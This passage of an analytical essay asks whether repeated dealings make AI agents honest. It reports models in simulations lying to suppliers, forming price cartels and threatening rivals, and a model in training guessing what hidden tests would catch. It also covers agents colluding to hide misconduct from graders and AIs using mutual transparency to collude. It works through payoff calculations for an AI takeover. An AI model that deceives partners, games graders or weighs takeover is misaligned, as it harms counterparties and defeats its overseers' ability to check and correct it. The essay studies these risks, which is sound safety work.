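A score for a whole year of trading would be closer to the human case. It would include the business that a liar loses later, but it would also cover thousands of messages, so the effect of a single lie would be hard to pick out. Training could then teach a general tendency more easily than a list of situations where lying is safe. The agent could become generally honest or generally dishonest, depending on which earned more on average in that environment.

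Language models don't have to learn honour from scratch through rewards, because they start from text written by people who already have it. Further training only needs to strengthen what the models learned from that text. But the text also describes many dishonest people, and training can strengthen dishonesty instead. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals if developers have trained them to talk like honourable humans, but they expect this to fail in a superintelligence.

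The experiments support both sides. Backmann and colleagues found that a moral setting made every model they tested cooperate more, even against its own interest, which fits the idea that models inherit human scruples. But in Piche and colleagues' experiments, models trained to maximize their own scores lost their cooperative habits and played greedily. So the inherited scruples are real, but training can erode them when the outcome reward favors acting against them.

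### What present training rewards

The argument that honesty benefits agents assumes that they meet again, see what others did and can respond to it. Much reinforcement learning of language models meets none of these conditions, because each attempt at a coding problem or office task starts afresh. If the task includes a customer or supplier, that party disappears when the attempt ends and never learns whether the model lied.

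The grader is the only party that a model interacts with repeatedly, millions of times. By the logic of repeated games, training should make the model honest with the grader only about what the grader can check. Anthropic saw signs of this when it trained Claude Opus 4.8, which it released in May 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that in roughly 0.1 percent of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the intent of the task. In some of these episodes, it decided what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. Anthropic thinks the effect on behaviour was modest.

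Training several agents together could supply the missing partners, but the result depends heavily on how the developer divides the reward. Anderson compares three arrangements and writes that only one is publicly known to be in use at the leading companies. In that one, called subagent training, a lead agent divides a job among other agents. If every agent's reward depends on the joint result, none gains by misleading another, just as a supplier with no bias would have no reason to exaggerate in Crawford and Sobel's model.

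But a joint reward of this kind gives the team no reason to be honest with outsiders. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important part in making its agents defer to one another. During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, a group of them attacked the company Hugging Face, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. Subagent training also favours short messages, because the agents work under limits on text and turns. People may find those messages harder to read and monitor.

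A developer could instead reward each agent for its contribution compared with the rest of the team. Suppose three agents each find ten bugs, and each one's reward is its count minus the team's average. An agent that helps a colleague find three more raises the average by 1, which lowers its own reward by 1. An agent that falsely claims two of a colleague's bugs gains 2. Unless the grader can work out who did what, this scheme penalises help and rewards false claims. Anderson expects it to encourage free-riding and false claims of credit, and to lead agents to hide their work so that others can't take credit for it. Stewart and Plotkin's generous strategies fail in a population of two for a related reason.

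Competitive training, in which agents make money in a shared market, most closely matches the conditions the argument assumes. The same traders can meet for months, remember each other and switch to other partners. Anastassacos and colleagues' Q-learners learned to cooperate under similar conditions, but they had truthful public records of each other's last moves. Without such records, competition can reward exploitation. Anderson expects conflict and attempts to gain power over other agents. He adds that an agent trained to resist exploitation may hold on to its current goal so firmly that it is harder for people to correct.

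Anderson thinks that adding a second grader to look for misconduct doesn't remove the problem. As long as misconduct earns a high reward, the model has an incentive to hide it better, or even to collude with others to hide it from the grader. The grader would have to ensure that misconduct lowers the model's reward on average. The earlier calculation about undetected lies applies here too, with the developer in the supplier's place.

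### What happened when Anthropic removed business training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that some of the training for its predecessor, Opus 4.7, focused on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then tested the new model on Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending-machine business.

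The model behaved better but earned much less. The balances below depend on an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before acting.

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |

Earlier models had lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no case of Opus 4.8 doing either, or of any other deceptive or power-seeking conduct of that kind. The model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. In one, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent and later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". It also often threatened rivals with a price war if they abandoned the agreed price. Anderson's statement that the misconduct "disappeared" when Anthropic removed the training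 is therefore too strong.

Anthropic attributes the drop in profit to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Some of that bargaining advantage may have come from lies, since Opus 4.7 deceived suppliers. But an honest buyer can still refuse to pay for a worthless membership, so the drop in profit doesn't show how much honesty itself reduces profit.

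Opus 4.8 also made mistakes that had nothing to do with trust. It often left its machine mostly empty. When it competed with other agents, it charged far more for a Coke than they did and wrote about "premium positioning" while its sales stopped. It rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times in a run.

Andon Labs suspects that too much reasoning caused part of the loss. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7 did, and about five times as much as it wrote itself at High. It therefore filled its context window more often and had to compress its memory more than twice as often, which could have made it forget useful details. The balances fit this explanation. Opus 4.8 earned $7,945 less than Opus 4.7 at Max but only $2,184 less at High. If removing the training had the same effect at both settings, it would explain at most about $2,200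 of the gap at Max, leaving about $5,800 due to something else.

The gap at Max is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is far larger than the ±$1,181 margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 4.7's average. The gap at High is less certain because it is less than twice that margin.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that Anthropic changed more than one thing between the two models. Opus 4.8 was better at several skills and more honest in work unrelated to business. Anthropic reports, for example, that it was less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. Removing the business training may have caused the greater honesty in other work too, or other changes may have improved conduct in the vending business. Anthropic says it monitors how different training environments affect a model's alignment, so its diagnosis probably rests on more than this comparison, but it gives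 no figures for the link between the business training and the model's conduct.

The removed component also combined business practice with repeated exposure to opponents who lie. An agent might learn to lie from either, and a comparison that drops both can't separate their effects. To separate them, a developer could train otherwise identical versions of one model with both parts, with each part alone and with neither. A further version could keep both parts but deal with suppliers who tell each other which buyers lie and stop selling to them. If that version stayed honest and still made money, it would be much stronger evidence that honesty pays than anything Opus 4.8 did.

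The case counts against a simple form of the optimistic argument. If Anthropic's diagnosis is right, teaching an agent to do well in business among untrustworthy partners made it less honest. How far this applies to repeated dealings depends on whether the simulated partners could discover a lie and respond to it, since the argument gives a reason to expect honesty only when partners can do both.

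GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs never caught lying, later earned more than Opus 4.7, so the case does not establish that an agent has to choose between honesty and profit. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills while keeping conduct ethical. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, it also said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misconduct.

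Dropping the training may also have weakened the model outside business. In several settings, Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Mowshowitz strongly suspects that this is because Opus 4.8 lacked practice against adversarial agents, which is plausible but still a guess. If so, the developer needs a way to teach models to be suspicious of others without teaching them to deceive.

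### Signs of a sensible knave

Better conduct does not reveal a model's reasons. When Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it seemed to Andon Labs to fear the consequences rather than object on principle. It turned down one cartel as "risky and probably against the rules". It joined another after considering whether it would "get reported for" doing so. It noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, but decided that price coordination didn't count. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused collusion with the words "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains".

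These are a few excerpts, and a model's written reasoning may not show what drove its decision. Opus 4.8 also often recognised that it was in a simulation, so it may have reasoned as a decent person does in a board game, who asks what the rules allow and doesn't feel guilty about bankrupting the other players.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, went back to lying to suppliers about competing quotes, yet it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort setting. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if both models were equally inclined to collude.

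Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, however, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* speculates that the model's limits depend on how easy an act is to detect rather than how much harm it does. That would make the model much like Hume's knave. But human writing condemns insurance fraud more plainly than hard bargaining or quiet price coordination, so a model that learned its scruples from that writing could draw the line in the same place. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing the model on acts that are easy to detect but widely tolerated, and on others that are hard to detect but widely condemned.

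Researchers can also check whether a model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79 percent accuracy, up from 68 percent for Opus 4.7. Because the model is good at recognising tests, Anthropic suppressed its internal signs of suspecting one. The model's behaviour changed only modestly, which is some evidence against the idea that it behaves well merely because it thinks developers are watching.

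That experiment doesn't rule out the knave in the parts example, though, because an agent can be certain both that a supplier is real and that the supplier can't check a rival's quote. To catch such an agent, a developer would have to keep a record of the truth that the agent doesn't expect anyone to consult, then compare how often the agent lies when the other side can check its claims and when it can't.

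## Unequal power and the last round

A developer who catches an agent lying can retrain it only while the developer still controls it. Similarly, repeated dealings restrain an agent only if the other side can hurt it or has something it needs.

### When retaliation stops hurting

Suppose the buyer in the parts example grows until it can make most of its own parts. The supplier still notices every lie and retaliates permanently, so the threshold for honesty is still (T − R)/(T − P). A lie still gains the buyer 2, but P, its payoff after cooperation breaks down, rises above 1.

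| Buyer's monthly payoff after a breakdown | Lowest discount factor at which honesty pays | Average length of dealings this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 months |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 months |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 months |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 11 months |
| 3 | none | – |

At 2.8, the buyer gains 2 by cheating and then loses only 0.2 in each later month. At 3 it loses nothing in later months, so no degree of patience makes honesty the better choice. The supplier's payoffs haven't changed, so its threshold is still 0.5. Retaliation can therefore fail to restrain the stronger side while still keeping the weaker side honest.

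The weaker side can sometimes save the relationship by accepting worse terms. In the unequal arrangement described earlier, the buyer averages 4.2 and the supplier 1.2. Both do better than they would after a breakdown, which would leave them with 3 and 1, and the arrangement remains an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.95. A powerful AI might likewise have reason to leave people something, but perhaps barely more than they would get by refusing to deal with it.

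### Why a takeover resembles a last round

In the last month of a contract, both sides have more reason to cheat because nobody can retaliate afterwards. A successful AI takeover has a similar effect because the people the AI has overpowered can no longer retaliate, even though they and the AI may both be around for a long time.

Suppose an AI earns 3 a month by cooperating with people. If it tries to take over, it gets 5 a month forever if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The attempt has a higher expected payoff than cooperating if its chance of success is above 60 percent. The discount factor doesn't affect this comparison, because both choices lead to a steady stream of payoffs. If the AI also loses its first month's earnings by making the attempt, patience makes a takeover more attractive. With a 90 percent chance of success, the attempt is then better than cooperating at any discount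 factor above two thirds.

People would learn little from an AI's good conduct before that point. In Kreps and colleagues' model, a self-interested player with many rounds left behaves just like an honest one, and an AI that expects to be much stronger next year has the same reason to behave well now. People who foresee this have a reason to act first, which leads to the conflict that Salib and Goldstein describe.

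### A promise made while weak

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a deal in which people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence, and in return it promises to devote a significant share of the universe's resources to a future those people would find wonderful. They expect the AI to break its promise, because it probably wouldn't have anything like human honour and nobody could punish it once it was a superintelligence.

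Both sides might want such a deal very much. In one scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares, a reckless developer is two months from building a second superintelligence that would wipe out humanity and destroy the first AI. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the first AI could truly bind itself to the deal. But people would have only its word that it had done so, and an AI that was lying or mistaken about its future self would say the same thing.

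They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing. If you can't tell the difference, you should buy only if more than 80 percent of the cars offered to you work. The share of working cars may be far lower among those offered to you than among those offered to a mechanic, who is harder to fool.

The AI could offer tools for reading its own parameters, but people would have no way to tell whether the tools worked. It could also help build safeguards, but an AI able to design robust ones could make them easy to bypass later. Even a sincere promise might not hold, because once the AI matured, it would decide for itself whether the promise bound it. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare this to adults, most of whom don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

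Their historical examples involve people, who do have a sense of honour. European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes and drove them off the land once the tribes could no longer resist. In the eighteenth century, the East India Company offered to back Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's forces, as the region's ruler, but the company soon effectively ruled Bengal itself. Any harm to the Europeans' reputation evidently didn't stop them.

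Yudkowsky and Soares also mention treaties that the European side mostly kept, and rulers who rewarded their foreign supporters generously. We can't estimate how often the strong betray the weak from a few chosen cases on each side, but the cases do show that one party may treat a relationship as finished while the other still relies on it.

The prediction depends on the AI reaching a point where it needs nothing from people and nobody else can hurt it. The main replies are that it may not reach that point, or that people should make a deal before it does.

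### Trade under a system of law

Some optimists argue that an AI could find trade and contracts worthwhile without sharing human values. An AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips, and if it were exceptionally skilled, it would earn very high wages. A takeover attempt could fail, each extra ally could expose the plan, and fighting would destroy things that trade would have preserved. On this view, people could live comfortably on the returns from their capital, since they start out owning most of it.

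On this view, other AIs would also defend the law, because they need a predictable environment for their own plans. And every AI eventually becomes obsolete, so each has an interest in a rule that protects the property of those who can no longer protect themselves.

This reply restores the premise about punishment, because other AIs could punish a powerful AI even if people may be too weak to do it themselves. That works only if no single AI or coalition can defeat all the rest, and only if the others see a theft from people as an attack on the rule. They might protect obsolete AIs but not people. The governments that broke treaties with Native Americans still enforced property rights among their own citizens. AIs trained on human law might protect people too, but their own interests wouldn't require it.

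### Predators with a reason to hold back

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) allows the AI to be far stronger than people and to give their welfare no weight. The AI wants zinc, which people own, and can buy or steal it. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

| What protects people | What the AI does | What people get |
|---|---|---|
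| They can punish theft at a cost below the harm it does | Buys the zinc | The full gains from trade |
| They can move some production to a rival AI | Takes part of the zinc, if patient enough | A loss in every period |
| They produce more if the AI leaves them a share | Takes part of the zinc, if patient enough | A loss in every period, with no way out |
| They can refuse to produce a surplus | Pays in advance, if patient enough | The full gains from trade |

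In the second and third cases, the AI compares one large theft with a smaller take that it can repeat. If it steals everything, it gets S now and only s in each later period, because people have left or have stopped producing much. If it holds back, it gets M every period. Holding back pays when

δ ≥ (S − M)/(S − s).

This is the same formula as the threshold in the parts example, with different letters. Suppose stealing everything brings 100 tons this year and 20 in each later year, while holding back brings 60 every year. The AI holds back if its discount factor is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet a threshold like this easily, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies ahead of it.

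But patience helps only if s is well below M. If machines could take over the mines and supply 55 tons a year after the theft, the threshold would be 0.89. If they could supply 60, no degree of patience would protect people. Thompson assumes that human output is hard to replace, which the pessimists deny.

Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might leave zinc production to them, because its computing power would have more valuable uses, such as interstellar engineering. However, people also take up land and energy. If the people on a plot yield the AI 4 tons of zinc, and machines on the same plot would yield 10, the AI loses 6 tons by leaving the people there, regardless of how it uses its best processors.

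The other protections can fail too. Rival AIs might collude instead of competing for people's output, and several models in Andon Labs' simulations formed cartels when they were supposed to compete. A strong agent may not act on its long-term interest, like the kings in Borah's experiment, who drained a shared pool even though restraint would have earned them more.

Trade on credit restores people's power to refuse the next order, because the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined and so has to pay first. But this case assumes that the AI can seize goods and can't force anyone to work. Thompson discusses enslavement separately and concludes only that a patient owner would avoid cruelty that reduced output.

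Thompson writes that human welfare gets worse from each case to the next. It clearly drops from the first case to the third, where people are at the AI's mercy. In the fourth, though, people get the same gains from trade as in the first if the AI is patient, so the payoffs don't support a steady decline. They support the narrower conclusion that an AI has a reason not to ruin people if it wants what they will produce later.

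An AI that needs nothing from people has no such reason. Thompson suggests that people could bribe it to limit the incidental damage it does, but they would have to own something it wanted.

### Agents that can read each other

Cooperation doesn't need future rounds if each side can inspect how the other makes its decisions. Researchers had already found programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves, but two such programs would defect against each other if their code differed by one character. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) explains how FairBot, the program from the previous section, avoids this problem by looking for a proof that the other program will cooperate instead of checking for identical code.

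Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of it existed, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, a proof therefore exists, so both find it and cooperate.

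Another program in the paper, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates. People who trusted an AI unconditionally would be in the same position as the program that always cooperates.

Agents that can read each other's programs don't need to wait to see how the other behaves, so the method avoids the last-round problem. But it requires both agents to be readable. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

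In that game, cooperation breaks down even if only one side has this freedom. Suppose an AI can read people, but people can't tell a sincere AI from an insincere one. Whatever people do, the AI gains by switching to a version that looks the same but defects, because they can't respond to it any differently. People who understand this do better by defecting too. Tests don't solve the problem if the AI can recognise them.

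AIs may be able to satisfy the condition among themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best language models scored above 85 percent on a benchmark that tests reasoning about such programs, although a short program is far easier to read than a neural network. Duclaux and colleagues found that making programs more transparent to one another generally increased cooperation. They consider this dangerous because if developers have two AIs check each other's work, the AIs could use the same ability to collude. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that superintelligences will be able to make such agreements with each other, but that people will be unable to take part.

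*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. In each round, one player has all the power and either splits 60 units equally or takes everything. Each player's strategy is a written document, and a language model reads both documents and applies the powerful player's strategy. Among nine strategies, the most successful shared only with strategies that would share with it. The strategy that always took everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last.

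This works because every strategy spends half its rounds as the weak party. Glass values an amount v at ln(1 + v), so each extra unit counts for less. Sharing then lowers the powerful player's utility by 0.68 and raises the weak player's by 3.43. If others share only with those who share, an AI does better by sharing when its chance of being the weak party is at least 16 percent. The threshold would be 50 percent if every unit counted equally. An AI that might one day meet something stronger, such as a rival AI or another civilisation, could therefore have a reason to treat people decently, but it would have none if it were sure of its position.

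### Buying cooperation before the last round

The remaining replies concern AIs that could perhaps take over but might fail. As in Salib and Goldstein's model, such an AI has little to lose if it expects its developers to shut it down anyway, and paying it for good conduct would give it a reason not to take the risk.

If an AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and values every unit of resources equally, it will refuse any offer of less than half the universe. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) therefore proposes training AIs to value extra resources less and less. In its main example, w dollars are worth 1 − e^(−0.01w) to the AI. This value never exceeds 1, so a 50 percent chance of ruling the universe is worth 0.5.

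Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability q that people will pay. An offer of x dollars is then worth q(1 − e^(−0.01x)) to it. If q is 51 percent, $394 is enough to buy its cooperation, and if q is 90 percent, $82 is enough. If q is 50 percent or less, no sum is enough, so past a certain point, whether the AI believes the offer matters much more than how large the offer is. Forethought accepts that the scheme fails for an AI that is nearly certain it could take over.

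The training also has to get the degree of caution roughly right. An AI far more cautious than the one in the example would steal $10 with near certainty rather than wait for a larger payment that might not come. Forethought only sketches how to train such preferences, and an AI that merely acted cautiously in training could still want the universe.

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, avoids some of these difficulties by considering weaker AIs, with no more than roughly a 1 percent chance of a successful takeover. Even if such an AI valued all resources equally, it would accept a little over 1 percent of them, provided it trusted the offer completely.

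What people ask for in return also matters. According to *A Taxonomy of Barriers to Trading with Early Misaligned AIs*, they could buy evidence that an AI is misaligned, useful safety research, or a promise not to take over. They can often check evidence at once, but a promise not to take over only when it is too late. The sales that Salib and Goldstein think courts could enforce differ from a general peace treaty in the same way. An exchange has no dangerous last round if both sides complete it while people can still check and punish.

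Such deals may not be available for long. If AI improves quickly, systems that people can control without paying them could soon be followed by systems strong enough to refuse what people can offer. A company also can't commit resources that belong to future governments or to humanity as a whole.

Payments can also backfire. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* gives the example of a $5,000 reward for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed in the past. An AI could earn the reward by scheming and then selling the proof.

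### Whether an AI could believe the offer

Human promises to AIs are currently hard to believe. Researchers routinely deceive models to test them, no law forbids defrauding an AI, and developers control nearly everything a model sees. An offer of payment for a confession looks much like a test of whether the model has something to confess.

Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research built on the case in the organization's *Being honest with AIs* and suggested that companies adopt a policy on when they will be honest with their AIs. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns the suggestion into a set of rules.

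The company would reserve a pair of markers for statements that it guarantees are not deliberate lies. Only designated staff could use the markers, and filters would remove them from everything users type. An official would review each use and publish a report every quarter. Developers would teach models what the markers mean, and would not remove evidence of violations from the training data. The draft allows false statements between the markers only in the text used for early training and in tests of models that have learned not to rely on the markers.

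Some experiments require a model that doesn't know about the policy, for instance one that believes another company built it. The company would promise never to make a false offer of cooperation to such a model, with a similar exception for certain security tests. It would also save the parameters of the models it deploys, so that it could later compensate any that suffered from being deceived.

These rules restore the premise that conduct is observable, but only for people's conduct. They could give an AI a reason to accept a fair offer, but they don't help people tell whether it will keep its side of the deal. They are therefore most useful for deals that people can check quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to break its promises, but they still think people should keep their promises to AIs, even in research.

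An early experiment gives limited support for paying AIs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, offered Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters. In some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that Claude accepted more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But offering a donation changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections to Fish, so a channel for complaints may have been enough. The model was also far too weak to consider a takeover.

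Honesty rules out some safety research, because a developer that never makes false offers can't use them to find out which models would betray it. Many other tests would still be possible, including the earlier comparison between lies that the other side can check and lies that it can't, since that test doesn't involve an offer to the agent.
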